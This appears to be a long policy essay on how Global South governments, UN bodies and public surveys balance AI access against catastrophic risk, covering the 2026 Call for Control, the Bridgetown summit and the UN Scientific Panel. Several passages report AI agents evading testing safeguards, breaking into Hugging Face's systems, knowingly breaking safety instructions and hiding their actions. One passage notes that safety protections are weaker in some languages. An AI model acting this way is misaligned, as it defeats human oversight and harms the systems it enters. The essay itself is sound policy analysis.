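### Who supports the researchers

Someone who thinks extinction warnings serve Western interests may ask whether these researchers depend on Western AI safety funding, and the researchers' careers give some grounds for the question. When the CIGI paper appeared, Abungu was a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Iradukunda held a fellowship with a student AI safety group at Harvard, and another co-author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. CIGI has received money from the governments of Canada and Ontario and from its founder, Jim Balsillie. These close ties to Western institutions do not show who paid for the research or whether funders influenced it.

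The circle of researchers is also small. Abungu is an author of all three papers and Adan of two, so the papers are not independent confirmations of the same view. Western institutions often host even the efforts to correct the Western bias. For example, Brookings, a Washington think tank, publishes *AI Safety and the Global Majority*, a series in which experts from the Global Majority challenge Western-centric assumptions about safety.

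However, the researchers do not appear to have copied Western priorities. Most of the CIGI paper is about jobs, war, dictatorship, manipulation and culture. Staff of the University of Cape Town, Ghana's Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology and South Africa's Human Sciences Research Council helped write the agenda, which barely discusses extinction. In the ILINA paper, Abungu and colleagues even cited a hiring round at Open Philanthropy, which they called by far the leading grant maker in the field, as an example of its narrow focus on a few powerful countries. African governments could reduce any dependence on donors by helping to pay for the safety institute, which would otherwise need them too.

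### The Call for Control

Heads of government are less likely than researchers to be suspected of seeking research grants. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, representatives of twenty states and the European Commission published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call. The signatories mentioned recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and entered real computer systems without permission, and they insisted that AI remain under human control.

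The signatories asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for qualified independent evaluators. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They did not ask for a pause or mention extinction.

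They also promised to address the risks "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". This promise is modest, because they could keep it without narrowing the gap. They offered poorer countries help with assessing AI but didn't mention affordable models or chips. They attached no money or deadline. Still, the promise gives Southern governments something to cite if a later safety rule makes access harder.

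Seven of the twenty states are developing economies by UNCTAD's definition: Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Presidents William Ruto and Cyril Ramaphosa signed for Kenya and South Africa, the only two African states on the list. No country in Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed at the launch. India, Brazil and Nigeria were not on the list, although all three had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. South Africa signed without having joined that earlier declaration.

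Absence from the list did not necessarily mean opposition. Brazil's President Lula asked the General Assembly for regulation of AI the next day, and India had argued that safety should reach every country. Nigeria's speech that week is better evidence of reluctance. By 20 November, the list had grown to 32 states, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). That report did not name the twelve newcomers, so it is unclear from the total whether Brazil, India or Nigeria had joined.

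Signing the text does not oblige a government to spend money or pass a law, and it is too soon to judge the signatories by their budgets. South Africa's financial year starts in April and Kenya's in July, so neither government has begun a new one since signing. A better test will be whether they pay for people who can evaluate models, or require companies to report serious incidents. Okolo and Raji's complaint about Southern governments that sign what others have drafted may also apply here, since two Nordic leaders launched the text.

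### The Bridgetown summit

Barbados had more influence over the next event because it was the host. Nationnews' *Barbados to host international AI safety summit* (2026) reported the plans at the end of October, and the Barbadian government and the United Nations held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

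The main proposal came from UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. The framework described in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) would have states share safety measures, testing approaches, standards and basic transparency requirements. It would also require independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models and give every country support to implement the measures. Guterres asked governments to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

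Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety systems. This would help a country such as Barbados when a foreign model fails in a local clinic. It would do less to stop a laboratory from building something dangerous, unless independent evaluators could delay a release. The organisers also left military uses of AI off the agenda, although Abungu and colleagues give war as one of the main reasons for Southern concern. Guterres raised the subject anyway and repeated his support for a ban on autonomous weapons.

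Prime Minister Mia Mottley argued that safety and inclusion are inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. Gill cited World Bank figures that support this. High-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while the roughly 25 low-income countries have six in total, so most have none. If an AI agent attacked a power company in one of these countries, the company might have no response team to call.

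The summit's written outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in the South's AI capacity. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units to give every country a basic amount of computing power. These pools could ease the shortage that Segun and colleagues describe if some computing time were reserved for safety tests. Xinhua did not report any sums or contributors. The organisers had expected pledges but had not planned a negotiated agreement, so the Call to Action is not binding.

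Mottley said participants had also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's transport and communications ministry saw a direct connection with the Finnish president's campaign. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* reports that the minister, Lulu Ranne, thought the summit had heeded the Call for Control. Robert Chase, a Barbadian columnist, was more ambivalent in Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026). He answered "Maybe" to the question of whether a Terminator-like future was coming and said he paid attention when AI developers asked for safeguards, but his thoughts were "closer to home".

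### Liability and a right to switch off

Mottley made her most concrete demands in a public conversation with Guterres. She agreed that a frontier AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said this must be "a condition of the sale". Both demands would give a small country some power without requiring it to build a model or inspect a laboratory.

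Liability would matter to Barbados even if nobody there had bought the model. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's models to break into its systems in July. A Barbadian bank in the same position would have to trace the attack to a company, find a court with jurisdiction over that company and collect damages. Tracing the attack could be the hardest part, since OpenAI itself connected the Hugging Face intrusion to its tests. The court could take years just to decide whether it has jurisdiction, as in the Kenyan moderators' case against Meta. Companies could shorten the process by accepting the jurisdiction of local courts when they enter a market, but that would not help against a company that never entered.

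The right to switch off a model has a narrower use. It would let the government stop a system malfunctioning in a ministry or a bank, but not an agent attacking from a server abroad. No supplier can switch off an open-weight model that someone runs on their own machine. Switching off a model also does damage once hospitals and banks rely on it, so the government would need a working backup.

Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked these terms could refuse to sell there without losing much revenue. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before gaining access to markets. Such a condition influences companies when the European Union imposes it. Caribbean governments would have a better chance if they negotiated a single contract together, much as Segun and colleagues want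 the African Union to do for its members.

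## How United Nations bodies have weighed access against catastrophic risk

Since 2023, UN bodies have mostly listed access to AI and catastrophic risk side by side in their documents, although Mottley called safety and inclusion inseparable. Governments can easily agree to such lists because hardly any of them object to better clinics or to safeguards. They combine the two agendas only when their commitments on one change what they do about the other. For example, a fund for computing power might also pay for safety tests, or countries that accept limits on AI might get help using it in return. A few UN proposals would combine the agendas in this sense.

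### The High-level Advisory Body

Secretary-General Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, and the UN chose them from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the UN's *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They did not represent their governments or employers.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, counts the countries that had joined seven AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and only one of the 52 in the two groups that cover Eastern Europe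 and the West.

The choice of initiatives explains part of this result. One was a statement by G7 ministers, so no country outside the G7 could have joined all seven. The members also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which nearly every state had adopted. But a country needed to join only one of the seven to not be counted among the 118.

The Advisory Body wrote little about extinction. Its members cited the Center for AI Safety's statement in a footnote and had met people who feared "division and unemployment, and even extinction". The members did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and chose to concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. They thought compiling a complete list of AI risks would be "a fool's errand" and preferred to ask who was vulnerable to each risk, much as Singh and Vale had. This approach helps a minister decide whom to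 protect from a biased welfare system, but it is less helpful for a danger that would reach everyone.

The members treated lack of access to AI as a risk in its own right, listing underuse alongside overuse among AI's economic dangers. They considered it unrealistic to promise poor countries computing power that even the richest states and companies struggle to get. Instead, they wanted to "put a floor under the AI divide" by securing a basic level of skills, data and computing power for countries that could not otherwise obtain it.

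As in the African Union's strategy, weapons were the exception to this focus on milder measures. The members wanted clear bans on letting AI select and attack targets by itself, and urged governments to act on calls to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026.

### An agency for later

The Advisory Body considered an international AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but decided against recommending one. Its consultations had found little interest among governments in an expensive new organisation. Its members named developments that might change that decision: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, systems that investigators could not trace to any person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. They also warned that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear, so they wanted a scientific panel to monitor for threats.

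If governments did create an agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) offered a model for combining access with control. It helps states use nuclear technology for power generation, medicine and farming, and in return they accept safeguards against turning it into weapons. The Advisory Body doubted that this bargain would transfer easily to AI. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material needed to make them. But companies hold much of the world's AI capability, and weaponised AI may be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

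The nuclear bargain also mainly restrains the countries that receive help. Much of the danger from frontier AI comes from its developers, so a promise by Barbados never to build a dangerous model would make almost nobody safer. An equivalent bargain would have to bind the United States, China and their companies.

### Two resolutions and a compact

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, while the Advisory Body was still working. The United States led the first, in March, on using "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. China led the second, in July, on international cooperation in capacity-building. Both passed without a vote, so each power accepted the other's text. The American title mentioned both safety and development, but it used "safe" to describe the AI that people should use for development, which is far from asking for restraints on the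 strongest models.

That September, governments adopted the Global Digital Compact by consensus. It is a non-binding framework for cooperation on digital technology that covers AI along with internet connections, data and digital public services. In it, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue, as the Advisory Body had recommended. The Advisory Body's other five recommendations have had mixed results. *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* (Schoemaker, 2026) describes the state of the capacity network, the fund and the work on data in September 2026.

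| Recommendation | Purpose | Counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks | A 40-member panel that publishes reports and briefs |
| Policy dialogue | Let all governments compare rules and share incidents | A Global Dialogue, first held in July 2026 |
| Standards exchange | Compare technical standards and find gaps | Discussion at the Dialogue of how to make rules compatible |
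| Capacity development network | Share training, data and computing power | A network with centres nominated in more than 20 countries |
| Global fund | Pay for computing power, data and testing tools | A proposal for $3 billion |
| Data framework | Agree principles for sharing and trading training data | A working group on data governance |
| AI office | Coordinate the UN's work on AI | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

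The cheaper proposals have advanced furthest. A panel and a conference need money for staff, rooms and travel, while the fund needs billions of dollars from governments or companies.

### The Scientific Panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue in a single resolution. The Secretary-General invited nominations and proposed 40 people for the panel, under a rule that no more than two could share a nationality or an employer. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The votes against came from one rich country, the United States, and one developing country, Paraguay.

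The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a narrow role. It assesses evidence without telling governments what to do, and it covers only non-military AI. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes this as a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate".

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* argues that such a mandate cannot be non-political, because somebody has to decide what counts as a risk or an opportunity. A panel could report accurately on loss of control and still neglect data labellers by never choosing to study them. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, is more sympathetic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke argues that scientific advice has to take account of politics for governments to use it, but that scientists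 need freedom from political influence to be credible.

Both concerns had a prominent advocate among the Panel's co-chairs. Yoshua Bengio of Canada had signed the 2023 extinction statement, and when the Panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, he warned that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, feared that humanity would miss the gains it had been promised, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

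UN News (2026) summarised the task in the report as unlocking AI's benefits while preventing its growing risks. In a United Nations statement, the UN's technology envoy, Gill, pointed out that those benefits reach places that already have institutions, skills and data, and that elsewhere the same technology can displace workers and deepen dependence. Neither summary includes guidance for governments that lack the resources to pursue both aims at once.

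### A brief on control and a brief on capacity

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The immediate lesson was that those running the tests had overlooked basic security practices. A more serious concern was that current training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

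In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable. The Panel found some useful practices in aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but doubted that these would be enough for more capable agents. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread across borders.

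The second brief, published just before the Bridgetown summit in November, was about capacity-building. The Panel advised countries that they could benefit from AI without building frontier models, by using existing systems, adapting open-weight models or developing narrow ones for particular tasks. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports documented benefits from task-specific systems in health and agriculture. The Panel thought data offered the most scope for reuse, although it attracted the least investment. A good collection of recordings in a local language, for instance, could help developers train many later models.

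In its November brief, the Panel also called for effective guardrails for frontier models before and during deployment, alongside its advice on local systems. Countries that followed this approach could "sidestep many AI risks", according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). That is plausible for risks from the systems a country uses itself, since a model that only recognises cassava disease cannot carry out a cyberattack. But the September brief dealt with agents that cross borders, and a country that followed all the advice on local models could still be exposed to an agent that escaped from a laboratory abroad.

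The Panel's findings on language bear on both access and catastrophic risk. In some of the languages that models handle poorly, people can also get round the safety protections more easily. Someone anywhere in the world could use such a language to ask for help with a weapon. The weakness that leads a model to give a farmer poor advice might therefore also help an attacker. Tests designed with native speakers could reveal both problems, so paying for local capacity would also make a frontier model safer.

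### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Advisory Body had suggested two policy meetings a year, one more about opportunities and the other more about risks, but governments created a single annual Dialogue. Its mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, includes helping AI to serve the UN's development goals and closing digital divides. The organisers still made access and capacity-building a separate theme from safety, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

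The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired it, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Delegations came from 163 countries, far more than had joined any of the Western-led initiatives in the Advisory Body's count. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation, and does not include loss of control among them.

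The co-chairs also recorded calls for developing countries to be able to build, shape and govern AI as well as use it. Uruguay made a similar point for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. Schoemaker reports that Uruguay's representative said the next divide would concern "access to the capacity to shape technology". In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, called for the promises to be backed by money and measurable progress.

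### What Southern civil society asked for

The Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil society groups, was more specific about safety. Its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asked developers to support safety claims with transparent test conditions, known limitations and failure rates broken down by language and gender. It called for funding for regional testing centres, led by institutions and civil society groups in developing countries, to check systems before hospitals, schools or the police used them. It also asked for labour protections for data workers and compulsory environmental reporting by AI companies.

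The Alliance wanted moratoriums on AI that is incompatible with human rights law, including systems for mass surveillance and for making sexual deepfakes without consent. It asked the Dialogue to examine how the moratoriums could cover development and sale as well as use, and how to stop companies from testing harmful systems in countries with weaker laws. These demands were stricter than the Call for Control, whose signatories did not ask for a pause. But the Alliance did not discuss AI systems escaping human control. Its members evidently accept tough limits on AI, and would use them first to prevent harms that people inflict with it.

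A few days before the meeting, the Alliance and another civil society coalition issued a more sweeping set of demands. In the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they described AI development as neocolonial and said a handful of American and Chinese companies controlled over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. They asked governments to:

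- end "AI extractivism", the taking of labour, minerals, water and energy from Southern communities
- apply the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to international cooperation on AI
- hold companies accountable throughout the data and AI supply chains
- design data rules that promote global equity
- invest in public computing power for the world.

The principle in the second demand comes from climate diplomacy. All countries share responsibility, but those that contributed most to the problem and have the most money should do more. Applied to frontier AI, it could require the countries where companies build the strongest models to pay for testing and for other countries' defences. That would connect catastrophic risk to the South's complaint about unequal gains. It would also be awkward for China, which has long relied on its status as a developing country in climate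 talks but would be among the main payers in an agreement based on frontier AI capability.

### The proposed fund

The Advisory Body said "a relatively modest fund" could pay for shared computing power, adapted open-source models and good data where companies have little commercial reason to invest. One example was a model for training farmers in their own language. The current proposal is for $3 billion, a twentieth of the African AI fund proposed in Kigali. If it were shared equally among the Advisory Body's 118 countries, each would get about $25 million. That could pay for useful datasets and specialists, but a country would get far more computing power by pooling its share with others.

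The fund's $3 billion is a target, not a total of pledges, and the money has not yet arrived. In September 2026, Schoemaker still described the fund as proposed and named no contributors, and Congo's prime minister was asking the General Assembly to support it.

The Advisory Body's proposed fund would also support tools for security and safety testing. For example, a research group in Accra could train a model on the shared computers and use those tools to test it before a clinic adopted it. The fund would therefore pay for both access and safety. However, it would not restrain frontier developers, who do not need its money and so could ignore any conditions attached to it.

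### The Security Council and the two AI powers

France brought frontier AI to the Security Council on 23 September 2026, two days after the Panel's first brief. The Center on International Cooperation reports that that day's briefing was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. In a Council debate in September 2025, one speaker had already named loss of control as a danger, along with AI-assisted biological weapons and cyberattacks, according to a United Nations account. At the 2026 briefing, France argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge in biology, chemistry and computing that has both peaceful and harmful uses, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for international security.

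The United States rejected any move towards global governance of AI, while China accepts oversight within the UN. Two years earlier, the United States had led a General Assembly resolution on AI for sustainable development, though this placed much lighter demands on American companies than a new regulator might. The United States offers developing countries partnerships with American suppliers, while China offers open-source models that they can run themselves.

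The United States and China also work outside the UN. Schoemaker describes Pax Silica, an American-led effort to coordinate the AI supply chain, and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China and 28 other countries founded in Shanghai in July. The Center on International Cooperation reports a narrow agreement between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents. Such an agreement may be the quickest way to prevent a misunderstanding between them, but it gives no role to a third country if an AI agent attacks one of its hospitals.

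Choosing the Security Council also disadvantages the South. The Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, which include both AI powers, can veto them. Most developing countries have no vote there at any given time. They each have a vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are not binding. If governments took catastrophic risk to the Council and left access to the Assembly, poor countries would have the most influence over access, where the UN has the least power to compel governments to act.

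Days before the Assembly opened, Guterres had listed inequality, runaway AI and the climate crisis as "three existential threats", which offered a way to discuss access and catastrophic risk together. His use of "existential" is looser than Bostrom's and let him rank inequality, the South's main grievance, equally with loss of control. This may help keep governments with different fears in the same negotiation, but it will not help a finance minister choose between hiring safety testers and laying a fibre cable.

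### What the 2027 review could change

Governments are due to review the Global Digital Compact in 2027 but have not settled the review's scope. They could check only progress on the Compact's own paragraphs, or also examine arrangements such as Pax Silica and the Shanghai organisation, with countries outside those groups taking part. The President of the General Assembly appoints the co-facilitators who run the process. Schoemaker warns that the crucial choice may be procedural and may come before the next Secretary-General takes office on 1 January. Schoemaker works at the UN's own university and might be expected to favour a larger UN role, but the Advisory Body's 118 countries are a good reason to want at least one review in which everyone can participate.

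Schoemaker's proposals include peer review, in which governments examine each other's policies but cannot enforce the results. They already do this for human rights. For AI, other countries could ask the United States and China how they supervise frontier laboratories, and ask Kenya how it protects data workers and checks imported systems. The same review could cover both catastrophic risk and everyday harm, though a government could ignore the findings if it accepted the embarrassment.

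A wide review could also reopen the question of whether to create an agency. The Advisory Body had said that the prospect of uncontrollable systems might justify one, and the Panel has since found no assurance that people can reliably keep control of increasingly capable agents. The Call for Control asks governments to explore an international institution. Developing countries could support it on condition that it also provided technical help, as the IAEA does. The states most worried about frontier AI would need the votes of states that mainly want access, and could offer that help in exchange.

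The American position makes a strong agency unlikely for now. Governments adopted the Compact by consensus, and if they insist on consensus again, a single determined opponent could weaken the outcome. Some small states also struggle to take part because they have no official who can follow a technical negotiation, or no money to send one. Schoemaker wants the UN to pay for help with both as it opens the review to more participants. Without that help, these states would be unable to review the additional drafts they received.

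## Whether the Global South shares one view of AI risk

Developing countries often negotiate about AI at the UN as a bloc of 134, and writers often say they share a single view of its dangers. These writers describe people in the South as worried about present harms and people in the North as worried about extinction. *Cultural and Regional Influences on Global AI Apprehension* (2026) makes a version of this claim. It lists existential risk among Western concerns and traces African attitudes to colonial history and fear of technological dependence. But its list of Western concerns also includes jobs, privacy and biased algorithms. The claim could also be true of governments but not of their citizens, so each needs separate evidence.

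### Four types of government

In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) of Fudan University in Shanghai reject the idea that the Global South has a single position. They wrote the paper for a forum at the July 2026 World AI Conference, and they sort countries by their capabilities and goals.

They measure capability with five groups of indicators:

- infrastructure, such as data centres, chips, electricity and network coverage
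- research, such as publications, patents and datasets in local languages
- capital and industry, such as private investment and start-ups
- skills, such as AI researchers and technical staff in government
- institutions, such as data protection laws and regulators.

Cai and Guan then sort countries into low, medium and medium-high tiers. They have no "high" tier because they think virtually no Southern country approaches the United States or China, which means they leave China out of the countries they classify.

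Cai and Guan look at a government's strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships to find out what it wants. Its main priority, or orientation, may be development, compliance with safety rules, autonomy, or influence through regional and multilateral bodies. Cai and Guan combine orientation with capability to get four main types. The last column of the table shows which of the named countries signed the Call for Control of frontier AI when it appeared in September 2026.

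| Type | Capability and approach | Countries named | Signed at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Low to medium; AI serves farming, health and public services | Nigeria, Kenya, Rwanda, Ghana, Senegal and most other African Union members | Kenya |
| Rule-balancing | Medium; flexible rules agreed with neighbours | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam, Philippines | Singapore |
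| Sovereignty-shaping | Medium-high; own rules and infrastructure | India, Brazil, United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, Egypt, South Africa, Mexico | South Africa, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| External-embedding | Weak; rules borrowed from abroad | Costa Rica, Uruguay, Fiji, Cambodia, most Pacific and Caribbean states | None |

The types fairly closely match what governments asked for in 2026. India defended its right to national models at the General Assembly, and Congo wanted a capacity-building fund. Cai and Guan also predicted that the South would cooperate loosely on practical matters such as affordable computing power, without becoming a third pole beside the established powers. Four months later, participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of chips.

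The types are much less useful for predicting who would support controls on frontier AI. Kenya and Nigeria belong to the same type and rank 68th and 70th in the government AI readiness index that Cai and Guan use. Yet Kenya signed the Call for Control in the same week that Nigeria rejected "paranoia" at the UN. Brazil and South Africa are both sovereignty-shaping, but only South Africa signed. Three of the eight sovereignty-shaping countries signed, a higher share than in any other group, but the numbers are too small to be strong evidence. Later signatures may also have changed the pattern.

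Barbados also fits poorly with the account of Cai and Guan, who expect most Caribbean states to borrow their rules from the European Union, UNESCO or regional bodies. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, hosted a safety summit and demanded a right to switch off foreign companies' models. She did this in partnership with the UN, however, and Cai and Guan had named the UN system as a place where weaker states can press their demands.

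One reason for these misses is that Cai and Guan do not measure how seriously a government takes catastrophic risk. Their "safety-first" orientation refers mainly to European-style rules on risk categories, human rights and data protection. They write that development-first governments resist narrowing AI governance to the safety of frontier models, which describes Nigeria's position better than Kenya's. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures*, which compares 56 national strategies, has a similar gap. It scores eight themes, from ethics and regulation to workforce and climate, but none is specifically about the most powerful systems.

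Some of the Fudan placements are also debatable. Uruguay is in the weakest group but ranks 55th for readiness, ahead of South Africa (65th) and Mexico (77th), which are in the strongest group. Cai and Guan acknowledge that they partly estimated the capability tiers and covered only about 22 countries and regions of more than 150 economies. They also say that a country can behave like one type on data protection and another on industrial policy. This flexibility is realistic, but it makes the types harder to refute and less useful for forecasting.

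### How concerned people are

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports one of the most careful surveys of ordinary people, which the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted in 25 countries in the first half of 2025. Pew interviewed people in person in Argentina, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye, all of which UNCTAD counts as developing. It asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

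| Country | More concerned | More excited | No answer | Had heard nothing about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 5% | 30% |
| Mexico | 35% | 13% | 5% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 5% | 43% |
| Kenya | 31% | 17% | 9% | 49% |
| South Africa | 30% | 18% | 10% | 34% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 26% | 35% |
| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 1% | 21% |

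The median share of people who were mainly concerned about AI was 31% in the nine developing countries and 36% in the other sixteen. Concern varied much more within each group, from 19% in India to 48% in Brazil among the developing countries, and from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy among the others. Living in the Global South is therefore a weak predictor of whether someone is mainly concerned about AI.

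### Jobs, misuse and loss of control

The results change when pollsters ask about jobs. At the end of 2025, Gallup International asked more than 60,000 people in 61 countries whether they worried that AI could replace their own job. The Star's *South-East Asians are very worried about AI* (2026) reported that 36% were worried and 46% were not. The net score, which is the share worried minus the share not worried, was +61 in the Philippines, +36 in Indonesia and +9 in Malaysia. The Express Tribune's *AI job fears vary across regions* put India at +40, second only to the Philippines. Indians were among the least concerned in Pew's survey, so a general question about AI in daily life can miss a strong fear about something specific.

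Low-income economies had a net score of +7, while middle-income ones were at zero and Sweden was at −44. This supports the idea that poorer people worry more about their jobs, but the pattern doesn't hold everywhere. Kazakhstan, which UNCTAD also counts as developing, scored −40, and West Asia scored −26. The work people do probably explains part of the difference, since chatbots threaten call-centre staff in Manila more than they threaten oil workers.

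Survey results can also depend on how questions are worded. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) analyses answers from more than 48,000 people in 16 Latin American countries between 2017 and 2023. Fear of losing work to AI peaked in 2018, probably because of changes in the question and heavy media coverage, the researchers think. If rewording can shift results within one survey series, comparisons between surveys by different organisations need even more caution.

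In 2026 the British research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, seven of them emerging economies. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, above immigration and energy security. Job losses, misuse and loss of human control over advanced systems were among the most common fears, and many people described scenarios in which AI "takes control". The results suggest that loss of control worries people beyond the specialists who write about it, but they combine all 15 countries, so they don't show whether the fear is as common in Nigeria as in Germany.

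Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. Brazil is therefore one of the more hopeful countries in this poll and one of the most concerned in Pew's. Both results can be right, since a Brazilian may expect AI to improve society overall and still feel uneasy about having more of it in daily life.

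Optimism and concern about AI often go together. Worldwide, 59% of respondents in 2025 saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, while 52% said these products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Those shares total 111%, so at least 11% of respondents must have held both views. In the same report, South-East Asian countries remained among the most optimistic, and nervousness rose most sharply in India. In a survey of 32 countries presented in Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), people under 35 were the most likely to be excited and the most likely to be nervous.

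Young people in poorer countries have high hopes for AI in schools. Nearly 80% of participants in a 2026 survey across eight African countries, India and Nepal expected AI to improve education, Stuff reports. The charity Restless Development ran the survey with academics at Makerere and Cambridge universities. People with such hopes may still not trust whoever runs the systems. In a 16-country study, nearly everyone surveyed in India, Kenya and South Africa worried about how companies and others handle their data, according to Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey*.

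### The people whom surveys miss

Online surveys exclude people without internet access, who make up much of the population in poor countries. Those who join online panels tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Weighting can correct the balance of ages or regions, but it cannot recover the opinions of villagers the survey never reached.

Two studies disagree about whether people in richer or poorer countries know more about AI. In Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, people in emerging economies report more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones. Poushter and colleagues found that people in richer countries had heard much more about AI, with a correlation of 0.81 between national income per person and the share who had heard "a lot". The Melbourne study also found that 66% of people used AI regularly,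 while Microsoft's estimates for generative AI are below 30% even in the Global North. The definitions differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the Melbourne study sampled unusually well-connected people. Its results may accurately describe office workers in Lagos but not farmers in northern Nigeria.

Telephone interviews reach more people than web surveys. For its *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the UN Development Programme surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, by telephone in 19 of them and online in Germany and the United States. UNDP says the 21 countries contain 63% of the world's population and that interviewers worked in 36 languages. The countries included Bangladesh, Nigeria, Pakistan and small states such as Comoros and Fiji. The telephone interviews still left out people without a phone, and the difference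 in method makes Germany and the United States harder to compare with the rest.

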